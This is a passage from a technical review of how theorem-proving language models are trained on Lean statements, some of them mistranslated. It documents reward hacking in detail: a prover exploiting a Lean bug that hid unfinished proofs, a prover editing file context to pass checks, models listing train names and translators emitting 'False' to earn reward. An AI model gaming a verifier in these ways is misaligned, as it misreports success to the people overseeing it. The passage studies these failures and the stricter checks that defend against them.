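DeepSeek added proofs of negations to the training data. The negation of a false statement is a true theorem, so its proof is as valid as any other. This let DeepSeek train on mistranslations that it would otherwise have thrown away. Many of these proofs consist of finding a counterexample, which is a useful skill. Training on them may also make the prover more likely to try degenerate cases such as n = 0, which can expose contradictory hypotheses as well as false conclusions.

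How many false statements such a search can catch depends on exactly what the prover negates. *DeepSeek-Prover* writes the two goals as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where P is the conclusion and Γ stands for the variables and hypotheses. Read literally, the second search keeps Γ and negates only the conclusion. AlphaProof, by contrast, negates the whole statement, including "for all". For `cubes_false`, the version without the positivity hypotheses, the difference is this:

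```lean
-- Only the conclusion negated: false as well
example (a b c : ℕ) : ¬ (a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3) := by sorry

-- The whole statement negated: true
example : ¬ ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 :=
  fun h => h 0 1 1 (by norm_num)
```

The first example is the statement that a³ + b³ = c³ for all natural numbers, which is false when all three are 1. The second is the weaker statement that the equation has at least one solution, and its proof uses 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If DeepSeek's implementation matches its notation, it can refute a statement whose conclusion is false in every case, such as one with a wrong numerical answer, but not one that fails only in a few degenerate cases.

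The two versions also treat vacuous statements differently. If the hypotheses in Γ are contradictory, both P and ¬P are provable, so a vacuous statement that slipped through the filter would produce a training example whichever search finished first. Negating the whole statement ensures that the statement and its negation can't both be proved, but it doesn't remove the vacuous statement, because that statement is true and has no disproof.

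DeepSeek retrained the model on the collected proofs and repeated the process, including translation. Over four rounds, the model's solve rate on the miniF2F test problems rose from 34.0% to 46.3%.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof for the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and the combined score matched that of a silver medallist. DeepMind published the full description of AlphaProof in November 2025.

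A fine-tuned version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translated the 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. DeepMind produced many versions of each problem to make it more likely that at least one was correct, but this doesn't reduce the share of statements that are wrong. If a problem asked for a number or a function, the system also inserted a plausible answer, and a wrong answer made the statement false even when the rest of the translation was correct.

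Shortly before the competition, a panel of about three Lean experts checked one translation for each of 50 IMO problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Hubert and colleagues report that 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations were correct. The IMO rate was 81.3% in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics. The training problems may have been easier to translate, so these figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the 80 million training translations. If 40% of those were also wrong, AlphaProof had about 32 million misformalized statements to train on.

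DeepMind tested some translations for faithfulness to improve the translator. For problems that experts had already formalized, a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the machine's statement was equivalent to the expert's. Translations it proved equivalent became new training examples, which helped expand the translator's training set from about 7,000 examples to 70,000.

Logical equivalence is a weak requirement because any two true statements are equivalent. A prover that can prove both `cubes_weak` and `cubes` can therefore prove them equivalent, even though one is trivial and the other is hard. This makes the test least reliable on easy problems, which the prover can solve outright. On hard problems, the prover has to derive one statement from the other, which usually works only if they mean nearly the same thing.

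### What AlphaProof practised

A scheduler, which DeepMind calls the matchmaker, decided which statements AlphaProof worked on. It randomly assigned each attempt to proving or disproving, and in the main training run half of the attempts were disproofs. It then adjusted each statement's priority according to the results of recent attempts. Hubert and colleagues list the weights in their supplement:

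| Category | Recent results | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | Never tried, tried fewer than 8 times, or solved on some attempts but not all | 1.0 |
| Undecided | Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | Disproved once | 0 |

This arrangement handles the most obvious errors well. AlphaProof would quickly refute `cubes_false` and never be given it again. It would prove `cubes_vacuous` on every attempt, and after 12 successes the statement would have a thousandth of the priority of an untried problem.

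Like the difficulty filters described earlier, the scheduler favours statements whose flaw the prover finds only sometimes. Suppose AlphaProof can't prove `cubes` but occasionally finds the shortcut for `cubes_weak`. The faithful statement is then undecided, with a weight of 0.1, and the weakened one counts as interesting, with a weight of 1.0. AlphaProof would practise the wrong version ten times as often until it had mastered the shortcut. Harder statements get more computation per attempt, which partly compensates for this. The number of simulated steps starts at 250 and grows by 17% with each recent failure, reaching about 880 after eight.

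The reward also favours shortcuts. A proof loses one point for each tactic in its longest branch, so a proof with 20 tactics in that branch scores −20 and a two-tactic exploit scores −2. AlphaProof's network learns to predict this score, and its predictions guide the search towards short proofs. The search stops at the first proof it finds.

However, short proofs provide few training examples. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains its network to imitate single tactics from the successful ones, so a 20-tactic proof provides ten times as many examples as a two-tactic exploit. In the earlier example with 48 proofs of faithful statements and 200 of wrong ones, the wrong statements account for 81% of the proofs. If the faithful proofs average 20 tactics and the others 2, wrong statements account for only 400 of the 1,360 tactics, or 29%. In a system that trains on whole proofs and counts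 each one equally, their share would remain 81%.

Results from the 2024 competition show how well disproof works. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so DeepMind had Gemini propose 500 candidate answers for each and had AlphaProof try to refute them. A wrong answer turns a correctly formalized problem into a false statement. Within ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth, the hardest in the competition. Disproof can therefore remove nearly all false statements about moderately hard problems, but it leaves most of those about very hard ones. In training, the remaining false statements would stay undecided and continue to take up computing time.

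### Wrong on purpose

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by ordinary search, DeepMind generates a training set of variants of that problem. Gemini writes simplifications, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems, and a program systematically changes the hypotheses and the conclusion. This yields hundreds of thousands of statements, which only have to be syntactically correct. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem, with the same mixture of proofs and disproofs, and stops once it has proved the original.

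The variants don't need to mean the same as the original, so a simplification that was a translation error in the main training run can be used deliberately here. For a prover stuck on `cubes`, `cubes_weak` would be a sensible variant because proving it settles the case c ≤ a and leaves only c > a.

On a set of 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. Training on variants raised this to 58.3% but took about 500 TPU days per problem. The same training raised the rate on held-out Putnam problems from 39.4% to 56.1%. All three of AlphaProof's solutions at the 2024 IMO came from this kind of training, which took two to three days per problem.

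The original problem, however, must be formalized faithfully, because the prover uses so much computing power to search for any proof of it. At the IMO, experts formalized the problems by hand, but they were unable to formalize one of the two combinatorics problems for the whole first day.

### A judge for faithfulness

*Goedel-Prover*, a Princeton-led paper from February 2025, tried to measure faithfulness directly. It trained two translation models, one on statements from Lean Workbook and one on translations by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used each to write eight versions of every problem. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compared each version with the original and gave four independent verdicts of "Appropriate" or "Inappropriate". The paper kept versions with at least two "Appropriate" verdicts, then chose one of these at random from each translator for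 each problem.

This is the only safeguard described so far that compares every training translation with its source, and in principle it can catch all three kinds of error. The judge and the compiler together passed 46% of the first translator's output and 76% of the second's. After eight tries, the first translator had produced at least one acceptable version for 82% of the problems, and the second for 96%.

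Repeated tries help when the translator is sometimes right. They do harm when it gets a problem wrong every time, because the judge then has eight chances to accept a wrong translation. If each verdict on a wrong translation is favourable with probability 0.3, the chance of at least two favourable verdicts out of four is 35%, and the chance that at least one of eight wrong translations passes is 97%. These figures assume that verdicts and translations are independent. Real ones resemble each other, so the actual chance would be below 97%, but more tries would still make it more likely that a wrong translation passes. Requiring three favourable verdicts would reduce the chance for a single translation from 35% to 8%.

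The team combined 1.64 million filtered translations with 140,000 statements from Lean Workbook, for a total of 1.78 million. In the first round of expert iteration, an existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, attempted each statement 16 times. The team kept one accepted proof per solved statement, chosen at random. By the last round they had proofs for about 928,000 (57%) of the new translations, but only 22% of the Lean Workbook statements. The higher rate for the new translations isn't evidence that they are more often wrong, because they include many school exercises.

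The published pipeline does not search for disproofs, and two of the paper's examples suggest that doing so would have been useful. To show that a prover may solve a problem in one style and fail in another, the paper gives two pairs of translations that it presents as reasonable. In each pair, the prover solved one version and failed all 16 attempts at the other, which is a false statement.

The first problem is to show that a = 0 if the function 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is even. As printed, the unsuccessful version uses a in the function before declaring it. This can compile only if Lean treats the later declaration as a second, unrelated number with the same name, so the theorem states that an arbitrary real number is 0. The second problem is to show that 0 < x < 1 if log₁₀ x is negative. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −1/2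 is a counterexample. The prover therefore failed because both statements are false, not because of their style. A search for disproofs would probably have settled both cases, since the counterexamples are simple.

A wrong statement also got into the prover's benchmark results. The team initially counted 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench as solved, but PutnamBench's developers found that one of the eight was misformalized, and the team reported 7. This is only one case, but it fits the expectation that misformalized statements make up a larger share of a prover's successes when it can solve few of the problems. This prover solved only about 1% of them.

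The team also tried reinforcement learning with GRPO after expert iteration and found that the prover picked up what they call shortcuts. The average number of uses of `try`, which runs a tactic and continues even if the tactic fails, rose from 1.5 to 5.2 per proof. Such padding makes proofs longer but doesn't exploit a flaw in the statement.

### Why weakened statements survive

The safeguards of this period cover the three kinds of error very unevenly.

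| Safeguard | False | Vacuous | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the whole statement | Removes those the prover can refute | No effect | No effect |
| Proof of `False` from the hypotheses | No effect | Removes those whose contradiction the prover finds | No effect |
| AlphaProof's scheduler | Drops them after a disproof | Nearly drops them once the prover always succeeds | Nearly drops the easy ones, favours those solved sometimes |
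| Language-model judge | Removes some | Removes some | Removes some |

Disproof and contradiction checks are reliable when they succeed, because Lean verifies the result, and they improve as the prover does. But both test only the formal statement, so they cannot detect a weakened statement, which is true and has consistent hypotheses but mistranslates the original problem. Detecting that error requires reading the original problem.

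DeepSeek's quality rating targeted simple statements, so it may also have removed some weakened ones. Priority rules like AlphaProof's have a similar side effect. Neither method distinguishes a weakened version of a hard problem from a faithful version of an easier one. The only remaining check is the language-model judge, and Lean can't verify its verdicts.

### The case for training on wrong statements

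Hubert and colleagues see little need to remove unfaithful statements. They argue that each statement is a useful training problem, "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. They add that incorrect translations are often resolved quickly and are sometimes interesting problems in their own right.

The logic of this argument is sound. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a prover that trains on wrongly formalized statements doesn't learn false mathematics. Provers also learn from Mathlib's theorems, even though those weren't translated from a list of problems.

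During its main training run, AlphaProof improved steadily on three held-out sets of human-formalized problems. With two minutes of search on one TPU, the finished system solved 27.9% of the held-out Putnam problems, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a later model that relied on a Lean bug in some of its proofs. Wu and colleagues' prover improved by about 5 percentage points even though most of its training statements were probably imperfect.

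DeepSeek trained one model on proofs of highly rated statements and another on the same quantity of proofs of statements rated "fair" or "poor". The first solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems and the second 38.1%, while the model without this training solved 27.5%. The low-rated statements, which DeepSeek meant to discard, produced 70% as much improvement as the highly rated ones. However, the ratings measured how interesting a statement was, not whether it was faithful, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of wrong statements than of dull ones.

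None of these experiments compares faithful and unfaithful translations of the same problems. They show that training on a mixture of right and wrong statements can produce a strong prover, but not whether the wrong statements helped or merely did little harm. Trivial statements at least waste computing time. AlphaProof has to prove a vacuous statement 12 times in a row before the statement's priority drops, and it learns little after the first few proofs.

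Success on held-out problems is also weak evidence that a prover has not learned to exploit flaws. If the test statements are faithful, they contain no flaws to exploit, so the habit would show up only in a test like the paired one described earlier.

The argument also applies only to training. A proof of the wrong statement can improve a prover, but it doesn't solve the problem the statement was supposed to express. This matters little for 80 million practice problems, but a great deal for open problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, attempted 353 formalized open problems in 2026 and, according to Aarhus University, resolved nine of them.

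## Training runs that exploited the proof-checking setup, 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented cases, provers earned reward by exploiting faults in the software around the proof checker, not wrongly formalized statements. In 2025 DeepSeek published proofs that Lean's kernel had never checked. In 2026 the Chinese company Meituan found that its prover was passing nearly every training problem, mostly with invalid proofs. Meituan then repaired the reward and resumed training from an earlier point, which allows a direct comparison of the prover under the faulty and repaired rewards.

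### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unfinished proofs

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe how a general-purpose model split hard problems into smaller steps, each stated in Lean, and a small prover tried to prove each step. The assembled proofs became starting data for reinforcement learning with GRPO. In each round, the prover wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems.

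The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, where earlier open provers had solved 7 or 8. The small model solved 13 others, which brought the claimed total to 62. The paper called the small model's additional solutions unexpected and discussed them under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". It noted that the small model often used a library function that turns the size of a possibly infinite set into a natural number, and that the large model did not.

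In hindsight, the small model's PutnamBench results were a warning sign. When the models wrote proofs without reasoning first, the small one solved 23 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and the large one solved only 16, although the large model did better in this mode on every other benchmark in the paper. Reasoning first improved the small model's results on all the other benchmarks but lowered its PutnamBench score from 23 to 11.

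Lean users found the fault within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix relied on the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Another checking program, Kimina Lean Server, classified the first proof as unfinished. A search of the 439 published miniF2F solutions found one more such proof, for a validation problem.

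The `apply?` tactic searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. If it finds nothing that finishes the proof, it leaves a placeholder that works like `sorry`, and Lean normally warns the user. In Lean versions up to 4.12, including the 4.9.0 that DeepSeek used, combining `apply?` with a certain other proof feature suppressed the warning. Lean then neither sent the theorem to the kernel nor added it to its record of proved results.

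In the miniF2F proof, this loophole hid a false step. The problem is to prove that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The proof relies on the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which it states for any m numbers, including m = 0. With no numbers, the arithmetic mean is 0, because Lean defines 0/0 as 0, and the geometric mean is 1, because the empty product is 1. The step therefore claims that 0 ≥ 1 and has no valid proof, yet DeepSeek's software counted the whole solution as complete. The benchmark's own statement is true and did not cause the error.

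In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), Jason Rute, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, listed the checks that would have caught the fault. Other participants tried several of them on the miniF2F proof.

| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the unfinished proof |
|---|---|
| Looking for errors and `sorry` warnings | Finds nothing |
| Building the file with Lean's own build tool | Finishes without an error |
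| Replaying the compiled file through the kernel | Finds nothing, because the theorem is not in the file |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | Fails, because Lean does not know the theorem |
| Comparing the file with a reference statement | Reports that the theorem is missing |

The last two checks succeed because they look up the theorem by name. The others fail because they look for something wrong in what Lean has recorded, and it had recorded nothing.

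### Chance or training?

The participants disagreed about whether the model had learned to use the fault. Rute was struck that a prover had found such an obscure bug, but surprised that it didn't use `apply?` more often, since the tactic could have "solved" everything. Only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions contained it. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the testing, at first thought that the second ingredient was in the miniF2F proof by coincidence.

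Zhu changed position after finding that the small model's unusual library function also supplied this ingredient. Zhu now suspected that the skill the paper described was "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment". Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's earlier provers, added that none of the proofs Xin had seen from the previous version used `apply?`. Another participant, Leni Aniva, suggested that the trick was rare because DeepSeek had stopped training before it could become common.

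Both accounts are probably partly right. A prover has to find such a trick by chance before training can reinforce it, and DeepSeek's software would have rewarded the trick each time. The small model's frequent use of the function suggests that training did reinforce the trick. However, the function has legitimate uses in counting problems, and DeepSeek did not report how often the trick appeared at each stage of training.

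Without such figures, it is also unclear which training stage spread the trick. The small model learned from proofs from expert iteration and from the large model's reinforcement learning attempts, then went through reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek also used miniF2F's validation problems for training, so the invalid proof of the inequality may have become a training example.

### Lean's fault or DeepSeek's?

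A second dispute was over who was at fault. Rute called the problem a bug in Lean and argued that hardly any Lean users run an external checker. The mathematician Patrick Massot replied that Lean's kernel was sound and mainly blamed an AI pipeline that "simply doesn't check the Lean kernel accepts the proof". Zhu initially blamed the pipeline too, but then reproduced the problem in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project with none of DeepSeek's software, where Lean's own build tool failed to report an unfinished proof.

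Xin said that the previous version's checking program relied on warning messages and that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 probably used the same program. If so, the reward was 1 whenever Lean reported no errors or warnings, which is a weaker condition than acceptance by the kernel. Lean's developers were responsible for the missing warning, and DeepSeek was responsible for treating the lack of one as acceptance. DeepSeek's mistake had wider consequences, because any future bug that hides a warning could also let an invalid proof earn the reward.

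A newer version of Lean would have avoided this bug, but upgrading can break existing proofs. When a participant ran the miniF2F solutions in version 4.19.0, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because theorems in the library had been renamed. A prover that had learned the old names would lose reward for proofs that were valid in the earlier version.

### What DeepSeek corrected

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, tested the large model's 49 solutions with SafeVerify, a program that replays proofs through the kernel and compares them with reference statements. All 49 passed, so none depended on the loophole. Tsoukalas also read the formal statements next to the original problems and found two that were wrongly formalized and much easier than intended. DeepSeek received corrected versions, and the official result became 47 of 657.

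DeepSeek revised the paper in July 2025. According to Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says that this behaviour does not appear in the large model's output. DeepSeek also removed the invalid miniF2F proof from its published solutions and lowered one validation result from 18 out of 18 to 17.

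The lowered result is weak evidence that the large model wrote the invalid proof. One participant inferred this because the table reports that model's performance, but the validation results came from the whole course of training, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover also worked on the smaller steps.

The revised paper also reports that DeepSeek's model solved a CombiBench problem from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist by using a contradiction between hypotheses in the formal statement. The problem concerns the smallest period of an infinite word, so it is probably the CombiBench example described earlier, in which every sequence "repeats" after zero steps. SafeVerify would have accepted this proof, because the contradiction was in the official statement.

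### LongCat-Flash-Prover's surge

Meituan published a prover with 560 billion parameters in March 2026. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs on the training problems rose sharply around step 80 of reinforcement learning. The developers traced the rise to loopholes in the open-source software they used to check proofs.

The software checked that the file compiled without errors or unfinished proofs and that the target theorem matched the original. The prover could edit everything else in the file, because long proofs often need helper lemmas and definitions. This also allowed it to change the context in which Lean interpreted the theorem or to add unproved assumptions.

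Meituan wrote a parser that breaks each file into its components and checks for forbidden changes, then added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. The developers then had two versions of the prover, from step 100 of the original run and step 96 of the repaired run, write proofs for 1,024 training cases.

| Tests passed | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
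|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also has the right target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the parser | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model appears far better than the repaired one under the original tests, which 999 of its proofs passed, compared with 702 of the repaired model's. The stricter test, which uses the parser, rejected 713 (71%) of the exploiting model's passing proofs and 203 (29%) of the repaired model's. This left the exploiting model with 213 fewer valid proofs than the repaired model.

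This comparison is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference. Both versions started from the same checkpoint, and the developers judged both with the same tests. After 16 to 20 further training steps under different rewards, the two versions behaved very differently. If the loophole had only affected which proofs the developers kept, they would have written similar proofs. The original run's four extra steps are unlikely to explain the difference, because that much sound training should not turn hundreds of valid proofs into invalid ones.

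The table can't show how much of the gap comes from each reward. The original reward may have continued to increase exploitation after step 80, while the repaired reward reduced it. Separating the two effects would require the same counts for the model at step 80, when the surge had already begun. The parser may also reject some harmless files, which would make the true number of exploits lower for both models.

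The exploiting model may have produced fewer valid proofs because it used a loophole on problems it could have solved properly, rather than because it had become worse at mathematics. But further training under the original reward would have taught it little, because Meituan's variant of GRPO gives almost no training signal when nearly every attempt is rewarded.

Meituan noticed the loophole because it worked on almost every problem and raised the pass rate abruptly. Flaws in formalized statements would be harder to notice this way, because exploiting them can raise the pass rate by only a few points, which looks like ordinary progress.

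### Lists instead of rules

DeepSeek's and Meituan's software failed to do what its developers intended. A checker can also work as designed but test for less than the task requires, much as a weakened statement does in Lean. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

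The ordinary checker tests only whether an answer labels each train in the puzzle correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers also test each answer on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first test and fails the second.

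They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the reward, which came from the ordinary checker in one run and from the test with new names in the other. They recorded both scores in each run, with a maximum of 10 points.

In the run with the ordinary checker, the ordinary score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. This experiment is cleaner than Meituan's because the two runs separated before the exploit appeared and were equally long, but it has only one run per checker, with one small model and one type of puzzle.

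*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides some replication in other tasks. It builds seven faulty checkers from an exact reward, each of which corrupts one stage of the calculation. In every replication run, training with one of these checkers led to a lower true reward than training with the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave 368 shortcut answers, while the larger GPT-5 gave only 4. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Most shortcuts were on the harder puzzles. The models the researchers class as trained without automatically checked rewards gave none.

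The paper's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with such rewards. Two Olmo-3 models had this kind of training and gave no shortcut answers, while Olmo-3.1, which had more of it, gave 13. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. Training on checked rewards therefore seems to make shortcuts possible but not inevitable, and the controlled runs are better evidence that the checker matters.

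A list of trains, like the short proof of `cubes_weak`, correctly answers an easier question than the one intended. But the same trick works on every train puzzle, so this experiment and the one with the magic word are most relevant to training sets in which the same translation error recurs. Nobody appears to have published a comparable training curve for a theorem prover that exploits wrongly formalized statements.

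The renaming test doesn't carry over to Lean either. Renaming the variables in `cubes_weak` leaves the extra assumption c ≤ a in place, so the short proof still works. The researchers could write their test because they knew which changes to a puzzle leave the intended answer the same. Writing an equivalent test for a mistranslated theorem would require knowing the correct translation.

### Stricter proof checking

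After the DeepSeek episode, the developer of SafeVerify advised laboratories to build the safest possible proof checking into training, even if it was somewhat slower. In 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues similarly recommended using patched versions of Lean, checking every theorem's axioms, and including the strictest available verification in the reward.

An axiom check detects `sorry` and any axiom the prover has added. It also detects `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel and introduces an extra axiom. But while investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could fail to list any axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`. Lean reported a separate error in that case, so a pipeline that checked for both errors and axioms would have caught it.

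Independent re-checkers such as lean4checker address a different weakness. They start from a clean state and run everything in the compiled file through the kernel again, which exposes results that entered Lean's records without a proper check. The documentation of *AXLE* (2026), a cloud service for Lean, says that AXLE's own fast check misses such cases and would accept even a "proof" of a contradiction. It recommends a stricter program for code from adversarial or external sources. A prover in reinforcement learning should count as such a source, even though it has no intent to deceive, because training rewards any output that passes the check.

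Comparator combines both checks with a comparison of statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests models on mathematical conjectures, uses it with two isolated containers and no network access. The model has full control of the command line in one container. Comparator runs in the other and would reject an unfinished proof like DeepSeek's. The results still depend on the kernel, comparator and its sandbox working correctly.

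Developers can also test the reward before they train on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running many test inputs through the checker to find wrong answers it accepts. The paper does this for programming and similar tasks. In Lean, the collections of invalid proofs that come with lean4checker, comparator and SafeVerify could serve the same purpose.

Strict checks can reject valid proofs if their time or memory limits are too low. One correct miniF2F solution from DeepSeek took minutes to compile and needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory, and several participants in the thread initially failed to verify it. Such limits matter more in training, where a prover may write thousands of proofs per step. Each of DeepSeek's rounds had 256 problems with 32 attempts each, or 8,192 proofs to check.

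None of these measures detects a wrongly formalized statement. If a prover corrected one, Comparator would reject the file because the statement would no longer match the trusted copy. Meituan's parser compared each proof with its formal statement, so the 499 proofs that passed may include proofs of mistranslated problems. Meituan had tried to remove such problems beforehand with a language-model judge.

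Human auditors could cover both kinds of fault, depending on what they compare. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes using correctness labels for a sample of responses to adjust the training signal. In a simplified learning problem, this method reduces exploitation and increases the number of correct answers. An auditor who only reran the short proof of `cubes_weak` in Lean would label it correct, and would have to read the original problem as well to label it wrong. Tsoukalas judged two statements wrong in this way after their proofs had passed every software check.

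## Systems rewarded for statements they write themselves, 2025 and 2026

A prover given fixed statements can exploit only the flaws already in them. Since 2025, developers have also used reinforcement learning on autoformalizers, the models that translate problems into formal statements, and some systems write both the statement and its proof. Such a model can introduce a flaw and be rewarded for it. It can do this on every problem, so the share of exploitable statements in the training set no longer limits its reward.

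Models already exploit weak specifications that come with their tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against formal specifications. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only a non-negative result, so a program that returned a constant passed. Early in training, the model's outputs became short and repetitive, which the paper interprets as specification hacking. Leaked solutions in some tasks and partial credit for programs that merely compiled also contributed.

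### Rewards for compiling and for being provable

Suppose a translator has to formalize the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, and earns 1 whenever its statement compiles. The proof can be `sorry`, so the faithful `cubes` earns 1, but so does this:

```lean
theorem cubes : False := by sorry
```

The empty statement has the advantage because it always compiles, whereas a faithful translation earns no reward if it gets a single type, bracket or library name wrong. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that under 5% of GPT-4o's translations of undergraduate problems compiled. In the paper's example, GPT-4o expressed the problem's meaning but got the names of Mathlib's definitions wrong.

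Rewarding only provable statements rules out `False`, which has no proof, but favours `True`, which has a one-word proof. It also favours `cubes_weak`, the version with the extra assumption c ≤ a. If the prover can prove only the weakened version, GRPO makes the translator more likely to add assumptions that make a statement easier to prove. Adding such assumptions can earn reward on almost any hard problem.

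Developers of program verifiers have encountered the same incentive. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs and gives no reward for empty ones such as `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing, or `requires false`, which applies only under an impossible condition. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes verification could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might need many updates to return to writing useful specifications.

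A different problem arises in self-play, where one model invents theorems as practice for another. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the inventing model's tendency to write artificially complex theorems of little mathematical importance. These theorems can waste training time, but they aren't misformalized, because there is no original problem for them to misrepresent.

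### FormaRL's two checks

FormaRL adds a language model that compares each translation with the original problem. Its reward is

r = SC × CC,

where SC is 1 if the statement compiles and CC is 1 if the judge considers it equivalent to the problem. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 859 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet, without using their reference translations. The model wrote four translations per problem and went through the collection three times. There was no penalty for moving away from the original model.

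The share of ProofNet translations that passed both checks rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. On a new collection of textbook problems, it rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, compared with 7.5% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on 25,200 translated problems.

Huang and colleagues also trained a related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each check alone. Both runs produced useless translations, as the results on ProofNet show.

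| Reward | Compiles | Judged equivalent | Passes both | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% | `False` as the whole statement |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% | English text from the problem |

With the compiler-only reward, the model soon wrote the same simple statement for every problem. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write empty statements. The printed example comes from a problem about a complex function with a constant imaginary part, but even the theorem's name, `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, refers to the real part.

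Combining the checks prevented this collapse, but the paper's example from the combined run is still vacuous. It is meant to assume that the function is differentiable on an open set, but the hypothesis as printed states that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false for a set with one point. Another hypothesis is meant to make the imaginary part constant, but it only states that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts. Huang and colleagues present the example as typical output and do not say whether the judge accepted it.

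### The Cambridge study

Sorg (2025) reports the same failure in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, a workshop paper from Cambridge. Rewarding type-checking alone produced valid Lean statements with no meaningful content. Sorg therefore combined the type-check with one of two measures of meaning.

The first, BEq, is an equivalence test like the one DeepMind used for AlphaProof's translator, and it requires a reference translation. The second measures how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It gives a continuous score and needs no paired translations. Sorg trained with GRPO and found it important to penalize the model for moving away from the original.

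In the best run, the share of statements that type-checked on the first attempt rose from 17.29% to 26.01%. With 50 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one success rose from 76.41% to 85.46%. Training clearly improved the translator's Lean, but the gains in BEq were modest, so the evidence that training improved faithfulness is weaker.

BEq may understate the improvement. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) notes that it often rejects equivalent statements because the prover can't find the proofs connecting them. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) nevertheless uses BEq as its entire reward, on about 5,800 problems with reference translations. This leaves no judge to mislead, but it limits training to problems that have already been translated, and the model is rewarded for matching any error in a reference.

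### Mathesis and feedback from a prover

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), published by Huawei researchers in June 2025, adds the two checks instead of multiplying them:

r = R_ver + R_sem

R_ver is 1 if the statement compiles, and R_sem is 1 if a language model classifies it as an appropriate translation. The table compares the rewards for several translations of the cubes problem. It assumes that the prover can't prove the faithful version and that the language model detects every change in meaning.

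| Output | Compiling | Provable | FormaRL | Mathesis, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cubes` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `cubes_weak` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `True` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `False` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The original English sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

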